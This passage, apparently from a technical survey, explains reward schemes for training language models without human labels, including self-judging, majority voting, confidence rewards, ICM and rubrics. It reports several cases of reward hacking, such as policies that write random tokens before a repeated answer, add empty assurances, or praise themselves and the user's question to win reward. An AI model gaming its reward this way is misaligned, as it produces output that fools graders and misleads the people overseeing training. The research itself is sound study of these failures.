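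The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. An initial round of training on human-ranked judging data accounted for 2.6 points of that gain. Without the meta-judge, the same loop reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary self-judging.

The meta-judge also soon developed a bias toward high scores. Before the second round, it preferred the judgement with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0% before the first. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. The meta-judge is the same model as the judge, so nothing outside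 the model corrects its choices either.

### Asking the model whether it is right

A more recent method does without written scores. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show the judge a problem and a solution and ask, "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". A probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11, and 30% gives −1.20. With several judges j and questions k, the reward is a weighted sum:

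r(x,y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base graded its own solutions to the GSM8K mathematics problems without reference answers. Training on these grades raised its accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result with an answer checker. Some of this gain may have come from learning to put the answer where the scoring program looked for it, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues. The model grading the solutions was updated throughout training, but a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well.

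When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

Giving the judge some correct answers prevented the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's instructions for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. Stopping training early also avoids the collapse, but a developer needs some labelled problems to know when accuracy has peaked.

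The grading question affects what the model learns. In another experiment, researchers included the true answer in the training prompts, then replaced it with a random answer during testing. A model rewarded for correctness had learned to justify whatever answer it was given. When the grading question was instead whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the model did not do this and reached more than 80% accuracy.

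### Adding self-criticism to an outside check

Self-judgement can also supplement a verifiable reward. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, adds a self-critique score to a reward for the correct answer. The current policy compares its responses in pairs, and each response gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its score is the average of these results, so two wins and a tie give 0.83. This separates lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. But *AudioRSI* gives both rewards equal weight, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total as a correct answer that loses every one.

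*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reduces that risk by having a coding model compare only its attempts that passed all the tests. The judge is again the current policy, and it chooses the attempt with the better debugging and editing behaviour. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared its choices on 200 pairs with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat late in training, although the policy continued to improve. The tests prevented the judge from rewarding code that failed them, but there is no equivalent safeguard for tasks such as writing a short story.

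Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a self-critique reward that relies on written criteria. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Moonshot used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation to generate training data and to optimize the policy.

### Training the judge before the writer

Developers can also train the judge first and keep it fixed while the policy learns. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues did this at Meta in *RLLM*. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, answered mathematics problems, and a larger outside model labelled the answers correct or incorrect. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason in writing before predicting those labels. The trained judge supplied the reward for the policy.

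The table compares judges on one set of problems without reference answers. Judge accuracy is the share of answers that the judge labelled correctly, and the last column gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions. Before training, the policy scored 35.2%.

| Judge | Judge accuracy | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 56.6% | 38.8% |
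| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 81.1% | 43.4% |

Self-judgement (the first row) helped even though the judge was little better than chance. But training hardly improved the small model's ability to judge its own answers, even with labels from a much stronger teacher. The larger model learned a great deal from the same kind of training. Its improvement depended on training on this policy's answers. Large judges trained on other models' answers produced slightly worse policies than the untrained large judge did.

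The small model also judged its own answers to 1,000 open-ended prompts. Its win rate in creative writing, as evaluated by GPT-4.1, rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. Policies trained with two larger reward models, which had learned from preference data, scored 8.4% and 15.8%. A self-judge can therefore compete with a conventional reward model, at least when another language model evaluates the results.

### Writing-Zero

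*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to writing, mostly in Chinese. The judge and the writer both started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base. The judge first learned from 1,000 examples of criticism by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then from about 10,000 pairs of texts with known preferences. During the writer's training, the judge compared the writer's responses to each prompt with one of them chosen at random. A response judged better received +1, and any other received −1. The researchers discarded prompts where almost all the verdicts went the same way, because the writer learns little from comparisons with an unusually strong or weak text.

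Writing-Zero's score on the company's own writing test rose from 1.23 to 3.84. Training the same starting model with a conventional reward model, built from 200,000 preference pairs, raised the score to only 2.83. Some of the resulting model's responses had degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero. On average, 22% of its response explained or praised its own work, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

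The conventional reward model was more accurate on fixed pairs of creative texts, at 64.7% against 57.5%. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore doesn't show how well a judge withstands a policy training against it. However, the experiment can't show that comparison caused the better result, because Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the training algorithm.

A related model, Writing-R1, started from a version of the writer that had already had other training. People compared the two on 166 prompts and judged Writing-R1's text better 47 times, equal 106 times and worse 13 times. When they compared it with a model trained with the conventional reward model, they judged its text better 28 times, equal 120 times and worse 18 times. The first result is good evidence of improvement, but chance could easily explain the second.

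### Why comparing is often easier than scoring

A judge needs a stable standard to score a story out of 10, but it can choose between two stories just by comparing them. Suppose a judge scores story A 0.2 points higher than story B on average. Its strictness varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its reading of each story adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If it scores the stories in separate calls, A gets the higher score 60% of the time. If it scores both in one call, A gets the higher score 76% of the time, because the same strictness applies to both stories and cancels out.

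Averaging 11 separate scores for each story would raise the first figure to 81%, but would take 22 calls. Comparison also helps when scores cluster at the top of the scale. This happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which suggests comparison as a possible remedy for its frequent ties.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested several ways for Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own open-ended responses. The table gives win rates on two sets of prompts and the number of judgements needed for eight responses, with each pair judged in both orders.

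| Method | Judgements | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Compare each with one random response | 14 | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Compare all pairs | 56 | 8.5% | 14.7% |

Comparing all pairs of answers was clearly better than scoring each answer separately on hard prompts. The advantage is less certain in creative writing, where the margins of error overlap. Comparing answers in groups of three did better than comparing pairs on hard prompts, at 10.1%, but not in creative writing, at 13.1%.

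Comparing answers reduces random error in a judge's choices, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the judge overrates sentimental stories, comparison makes it choose them more reliably.

### Position, length and the model's own style

The order of two responses can also influence which one a model prefers. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet each pair in both orders, it scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Their own judge initially favoured the second response, but reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought its rate of choosing the first close to 50%. Training can also increase the bias. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge preferred the first of two equally scored judgements 47.8% of the time at first and 87.8% after one round of training.

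The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. If a judge always picks the first response, each response then gets one win, which removes the bias but provides no information about quality.

Length bias has to be corrected when training pairs are selected. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* picks the shortest response with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, any response with at least 4.8 points can win. In a fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, a tolerance of 30% produced an average length of 1,806 characters and a raw win rate of 32.0%. Without this selection rule, the average length was 2,063 characters and the raw win rate was 36.1%. The evaluator had favored the extra length, and after AlpacaEval's own correction for length, the shorter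 responses had the higher win rate, 35.8% against 34.7%.

A developer can measure length and reverse the order of a pair, but a judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure and has no similarly simple correction. If a judge favours its own text over another model's, the text may be better, and only outside labels can separate the two explanations. In a self-judging loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so a uniform bonus for its own work cancels out. The danger is that the judge may prefer the model's most typical responses, because each round then strengthens the model's habits.

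### When writer and judge make the same mistake

The central weakness of self-judgement is that a model's errors as a writer and as a judge are correlated. It uses the same parameters for both tasks, so a false belief that leads it to write a bad response can also lead it to approve that response. Suppose 20 of 100 medical explanations contain a serious error. An independent judge that accepts every sound explanation and misses 10% of the errors accepts 82 explanations, of which 2 (2.4%) are bad. If the judge instead shares the writer's misconceptions and misses 80% of the errors, it accepts 96, of which 16 (16.7%) are bad. Asking the same judge again helps little, because it still has the same misconceptions.

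The correlation is only partial, since self-judgement sometimes helps. In *Constitutional AI*, asking the model to criticize its response brought out knowledge it hadn't used in the original. In the experiments at Meta, even a judge with 56.6% accuracy provided a useful reward. These gains came from mistakes that the model could recognize. The small model didn't become a better judge even with its teacher's labels, which suggests that it couldn't recognize many of its remaining mistakes.

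A judge from another model family may have different blind spots, but models can also share them, as the collapse under four judges in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment shows. A larger judge works better, as Meta's results show, but the policy is then learning from a stronger model. In grade-school mathematics, where every problem has one correct number, supplying true answers for 1% of the problems prevented most of the damage. That experiment doesn't show how many readers' verdicts would have the same effect in fiction.

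## Can a model's confidence or self-agreement serve as the reward?

Some training methods reward a response when the model repeatedly gives the same answer, or when it assigns high probability to the words it writes, instead of asking the model to judge each response. These methods are forms of sharpening, and they work only if the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

### Training on the majority's answer

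In majority voting, the policy answers the same question N times, a program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most common answer becomes the label. The reward is

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

This is RLVR with a vote in place of the answer key. *TTRL* (2025) applied it to the test's own unlabelled questions, drawing 64 responses for each vote and training on 32 of them. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) still uses the same reward and only selects which questions to train on.

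Majority voting amplifies a model's slight preference for one answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The majority answer among 64 responses is then right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right about 5% of the time.

Suppose the policy integrates x cos x eight times and makes the same sign error in five of its responses. GRPO then calculates these advantages:

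| Answer | Responses | Correct? | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x − cos x | 5 | No | 1 | +0.77 |
| x sin x + cos x | 3 | Yes | 0 | −1.29 |

Training makes the wrong answer more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far this can go. If the majority answer has probability p and β is the weight of the KL penalty, full optimization against one vote changes p to

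p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 62.5% to 82%, 92%, 97% and 99% over four rounds, while that of the correct one falls from 37.5% to 1%. Real training moves only part of this distance each round. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability still converges to 100%.

Several papers from 2026 try to prevent this. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has the majority. Among other things, it tracks the share of responses that give the leading answer and how often the leading answer has recently changed. Neither statistic distinguishes a consistent mistake from a consistent correct answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement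 Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding every minority answer, whatever its quality. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check the answers, which can overturn a popular mistake.

### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards don't require a final answer, so a program can calculate them for any text. One common measure is entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

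H = −Σ p log p

If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0. Entropy-based training rewards responses whose average entropy is low. Intuitor, a method from 2025, instead rewards "self-certainty":

r(x,y) = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π(·|x, text so far))

Here U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so the reward grows as the model's predictions become less uniform. Other versions reward the average log-probability of the tokens or the probability of the whole response.

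He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tuned the settings for each reward separately. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. The two rewards that average over tokens, entropy and log-probability, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, completing one pass over the data without collapsing.

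### Early gains, then collapse

In an early study of prolonged training by majority vote, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 responses to each. They tested it on other competition problems. The model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On the two smaller training sets, the peak was about as high as when the model was rewarded for correct answers.

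On DAPO, the largest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen roughly a third to a half of the problems. The peak was 75% of the final score achieved by training with correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward suddenly rose, because the policy had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Training on one of the smaller sets also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

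Tuning the training settings only delays the problem. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while the rewards for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still matched the ground truth more than 80% of the time at the end of training.

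In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Some restrictions prevent or delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues labeled the problems once, by majority vote of the original model, and kept those labels throughout training. This was much more stable and produced similar accuracy, because the policy couldn't change the labels and so earned no extra reward for giving the same answer to every problem. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed collapse, even when the researchers judged difficulty by the size of the majority. Early stopping based on correct answers for 1% of the problems worked too.

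A small training set has a similar effect. He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. With few problems, the model can reach full agreement by settling on one answer to each. All responses then earn the same reward, so training has nothing more to reinforce. This helps explain why *TTRL* and similar methods can work on a small test set but fail on a large training set.

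The early gains don't prove that the model learned correct answers from the votes. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. He et al. suggest that training made the model favor its preferred answers more generally, which helped on problems where those answers were right. They also cite work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format.

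Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which is another reason for caution. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Qwen's scores on such benchmarks rise even with random rewards, while Llama's do not.

Collapse would also be hard to detect without correct answers, because the reward keeps rising. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR. In a test on seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. They say this measure needs no labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key.

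### Can two stories agree?

A program can count votes on the integral because correct solutions end in the same expression, but two good stories about the bear and the seal may not share a single sentence. He et al. acknowledge that many general tasks lack a suitable criterion for voting.

EMPO, a method in the survey, groups responses by meaning and rewards each one with the fraction of all responses that fall in its group. If the model writes eight stories and each forms its own group, every story gets 1/8. If the grouping is so coarse that all eight count as "a bear befriends a seal", every story gets 1. In both cases the rewards are equal, so GRPO gives the model no training signal. With a grouping in between, the most common plot gets the highest reward.

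*Semantic Voting* (2025) uses degrees of similarity instead of groups. A small embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, e(y), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of response i is

average of sim(e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)) over all other responses j

In its experiments on open-ended tasks, this method matched or outperformed self-judging while using 0.1% to 5% of the computation. This makes sense for tasks where unusual responses are usually bad. Eight explanations of a medicine may differ in wording, but if only one recommends a double dose, that one is probably wrong.

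The same reasoning is much weaker for fiction. Suppose three conventional stories have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to a fourth. The conventional stories score 0.77 and the fourth scores 0.5, so their advantages under GRPO would be +0.58 and −1.73. The fourth story receives the same penalty whether it is incoherent or the only original one.

### Finding labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method introduced by Wen and colleagues, looks for agreement among labels instead of responses. Two stories can't be matched, but "story A is better than story B" is a label that a program can compare with others. ICM searches for a set of labels D that maximizes

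U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, the sum of the log-probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to each label given its item and all the other labelled items. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two.

In a set of four comparisons between stories, if the labels all follow one standard that the model recognizes, it might give each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, so P(D) = 4 log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels were chosen by coin toss, it might give each one 50%, and P(D) would fall to −2.77. The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same. The contradiction count guards against this, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

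Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item and chooses the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the change only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.

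The search can return to earlier items and correct their labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

### How well ICM worked

Wen and colleagues first tested Llama 3.1 models on three tasks: judging whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true, whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, and which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless. Without examples, the models were about 60%, 48% and 50% accurate. Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on ground-truth labels in the first two tasks.

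In the third, ICM beat training on human labels. This comparison favours ICM somewhat, because only one person labelled each training pair, while the test used the majority opinion of four. ICM may have won partly by avoiding the quirks of individual annotators. In a further test, models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and training on the true labels both reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

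The most ambitious test used ICM to train a chat assistant without human preference labels. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, supplied the labels and was the base model for the reward model. ICM first labelled 6,000 pairs of responses. An initial reward model learned from these pairs, then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model, trained on the full set, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels.

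The researchers then used each reward model to train the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000 episodes. The policy trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised policy. The reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the comparisons, so this result is also a proxy for quality. Both policies were far behind the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised policy. ICM's labels were therefore competitive with human labels in a limited training run, but the experiment didn't test whether they could replace human labels in a finished product.

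ICM did less well in a later test with a stronger model. Reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average when trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by humans than on 5,000 labelled by ICM. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models were close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Training on ICM's labels did beat training on only 512 human labels, by 6%. Wen and colleagues explain that a model's existing abilities limit what ICM can achieve.

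### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the better one mentioned it. The instructions only asked which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. The model surely knows what the sun is, but nothing in the task connected the sun with quality. ICM can bring out only concepts that the pretrained model readily applies to the task, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* calls "salient".

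*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by treating coherence as a way to keep the trained model close to outputs that are likely under the pretrained model. This helps when the pretrained model approximates the source of the data well, which may be true for a widely shared taste but is not true for one reader's unusual taste.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested ICM on moral judgments. On a collection of everyday judgments, ICM's labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second benchmark, it raised one model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but another's only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. The second benchmark excludes ambiguous items, so its results show how well ICM recovers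 a consensus, but are little evidence of how it handles questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on such questions, though not ICM itself. One method repeatedly relabels the data using its own previous labels. It needs less computation than ICM and often produces labels about as accurate. They gave it mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions and wanted intermediate scores for the opinions, but it ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead, despite clear instructions.

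ICM could have the same problem. In the example with four comparisons, labels that always favour the longer story could be as predictable as labels that favour the better one, and the scoring formula would then give both sets the same U. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that such failures could go unnoticed without ground-truth labels.

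Wen and colleagues propose a more limited use for ICM, in which people write a set of principles and ICM labels which response better follows each principle. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

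## Can written criteria stand in for a correct answer?

The reader who loved poems about the sun had a clear standard, but it wasn't in the model's instructions. Developers can write such a standard down as a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to grade each response. The judge then answers several narrow questions, such as whether a medical explanation gives the right dose, instead of one broad question about quality. A rubric can also bring an expert's knowledge into training without requiring the expert to grade every response.

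### From a checklist to a number

First, someone writes the criteria. This can be an expert, a language model, or a model whose draft an expert corrects. A judge then reads the response and marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues use the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(x,y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x,y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a doctor writes four criteria for explaining a medicine to a patient:

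| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Names the symptoms that need urgent care | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Uses words a layperson knows | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −2 | Fault avoided | 2 |

The last criterion describes a fault, so the doctor gives it a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues reword faults as positive criteria, so a response earns 2 points for avoiding the double dose. This response then gets 6 of 8 points, a reward of 0.75. If the formula used −2 directly, the response would get 4/4, a perfect score, even though it leaves out the urgent symptoms.

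If the only criterion is a match with a known answer, the formula gives the same reward as RLVR. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

A single score doesn't show which criteria a response failed. An explanation that names the urgent symptoms but recommends a double dose also gets 6/8, although it is far more dangerous. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the marks like a student's answers in an exam. In the standard model, a response of quality θ meets a criterion with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward depends on the θ estimated from the whole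 pattern of marks. A criterion that good and bad responses meet equally often has little influence, whatever weight it was assigned. The method assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, which is doubtful for a story in which more wit can mean less tenderness.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. The models saw a reference answer to each question as they wrote, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, then wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

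The researchers compared two ways of using the rubric. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the marks. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Its relative gain over training on a judge's scores without a rubric was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

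The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench responses, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that this particular grader scores highly.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. They varied the material that the judge saw during training:

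| Material for the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and combining the two added roughly four points. Models could word the criteria as well as physicians could, provided the models had a good answer to work from.

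One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours. The two criteria with the highest weights require a particular formula and a dose of about 150 milliequivalents. This is an answer key split into parts, so part of the success of rubrics in medicine comes from ground truth already in the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one general list of criteria, such as conciseness, for all questions. It did worse than question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

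The exact weights mattered less. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the fault criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor fault criteria because they have to predict the policy's mistakes.

Rubric training doesn't have to make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became a third shorter. The researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

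### Rubicon

Competent doctors often agree on what a medical answer should contain, but people agree less about what makes a good story or how to comfort a friend. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group used rubrics for such subjective tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They built more than 10,000 rubrics, some by hand, some with language models and some with both. Each criterion has several score levels instead of yes or no.

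Their reward also differs from a weighted sum because failing a critical criterion can cancel all other points, which would solve the double-dose problem. Another rule reduces the extra reward for excelling on one criterion, so that vivid description can't fully make up for a weak plot. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, leaving out prompts on which the model already scored very high or very low.

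The resulting model, Rubicon-preview, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 for the base model and 68.1 for DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Scores on two writing benchmarks rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points. The largest gain, 13 points, came on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain would be 3.9 points instead of 5.2.

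The model got worse at some other skills. Its score fell by 1.9 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, and by 4.3 points on a programming benchmark. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently tested the published model and found a similar pattern of gains on several open-ended benchmarks and losses on two instruction-following tests.

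Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the "seesaw effect". When they trained only on creative and empathetic tasks, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell by 5.9 points. Training only on instruction-following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They therefore trained on instruction-following first and then on creative tasks, which reduced the conflict.

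Early in training, the policy also learned to exploit individual criteria. The researchers examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a rule that gives zero points to any response praising the user's question or itself. Training could then continue longer. The rule works only against tricks people have already noticed, which is a reason to keep revising the criteria.

### How models write and revise rubrics

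Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use models to write them. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a collection of about 110,000 rubrics generated this way. Several models propose criteria based on general principles and sample responses. The method then combines the proposals and makes the criteria harder to meet, so that they separate very good responses from merely good ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the training had prepared the smaller model for this form of test, and its score is weak evidence that it gives better medical advice.

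Criteria generated by AI models tend to be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared human-revised rubrics with versions generated by three leading models. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter.

*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate sets of criteria before using them. A model takes a response and damages one property, for example by adding an unsupported claim. The original is better in that respect by construction, so the researchers can count how often each set ranks it above the damaged version. They choose the set with the highest minimum accuracy across the types of damage. If one set is right 95%, 90% and 55% of the time on three types, and another 80%, 75% and 70%, they choose the second despite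 its lower average.

The chosen criteria guide one revision of each draft, and the model's parameters never change. A separate judge preferred the revised drafts to Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses 59% of the time. The tests provide a little ground truth for tasks that otherwise lack it, but only for deliberate damage, and real drafts can have flaws that no one thought to simulate.

Even a well-tested rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once all eight responses in a group meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the advantages under GRPO. *RARE* (2026) found that criteria reached this point throughout training, and faster in the later part. It then trained one partly trained model for 20 more steps, once with the original rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric led to higher final scores in all three styles of video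 production tested. Both runs also used the same order of data, so the difference came from the rubric.

Revising the criteria during training can also correct unexpected behaviour. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes research reports. During training, a second model compares the first model's responses to the same prompt and writes new criteria based on their differences. When the first model began to include irrelevant code, a new criterion penalising it made such code less common. This avoids the difficulty Gunjal and colleagues identified, because the second model can write a criterion after a fault appears instead of having to predict it.

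Some systems train the model that writes the rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the policy on groups of responses that the rubric separates well, and trains the rubric writer on cases where the rubric fails. *EvoRubrics* (2026) has the policy and the rubric writer adapt to each other as adversaries, and uses HealthBench's fixed, physician-written rubrics for comparison. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model writes a new rubric for every turn of an emotional-support conversation, because what a distressed person needs can change. All candidate responses within a turn share one rubric, so their scores are comparable.

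### Rubric Curriculum RL

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduces RcRL, a method that keeps the wording of the criteria fixed and changes how much each one counts. RcRL comes close to self-improvement because the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The model first read existing stories and wrote prompts that could have produced them, which gave 200 training prompts. It then wrote eight stories for each prompt. The judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's score on that criterion was the share of comparisons it won. As in the experiments at Meta, comparing stories was easier for the judge than scoring each one.

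Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. Plot coherence and character depth come next, and originality is the thirteenth and last. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

Take a group of four stories during the third phase. One of them wins two of its three comparisons on following the prompt, one of three on plot and all three on character. Its reward is

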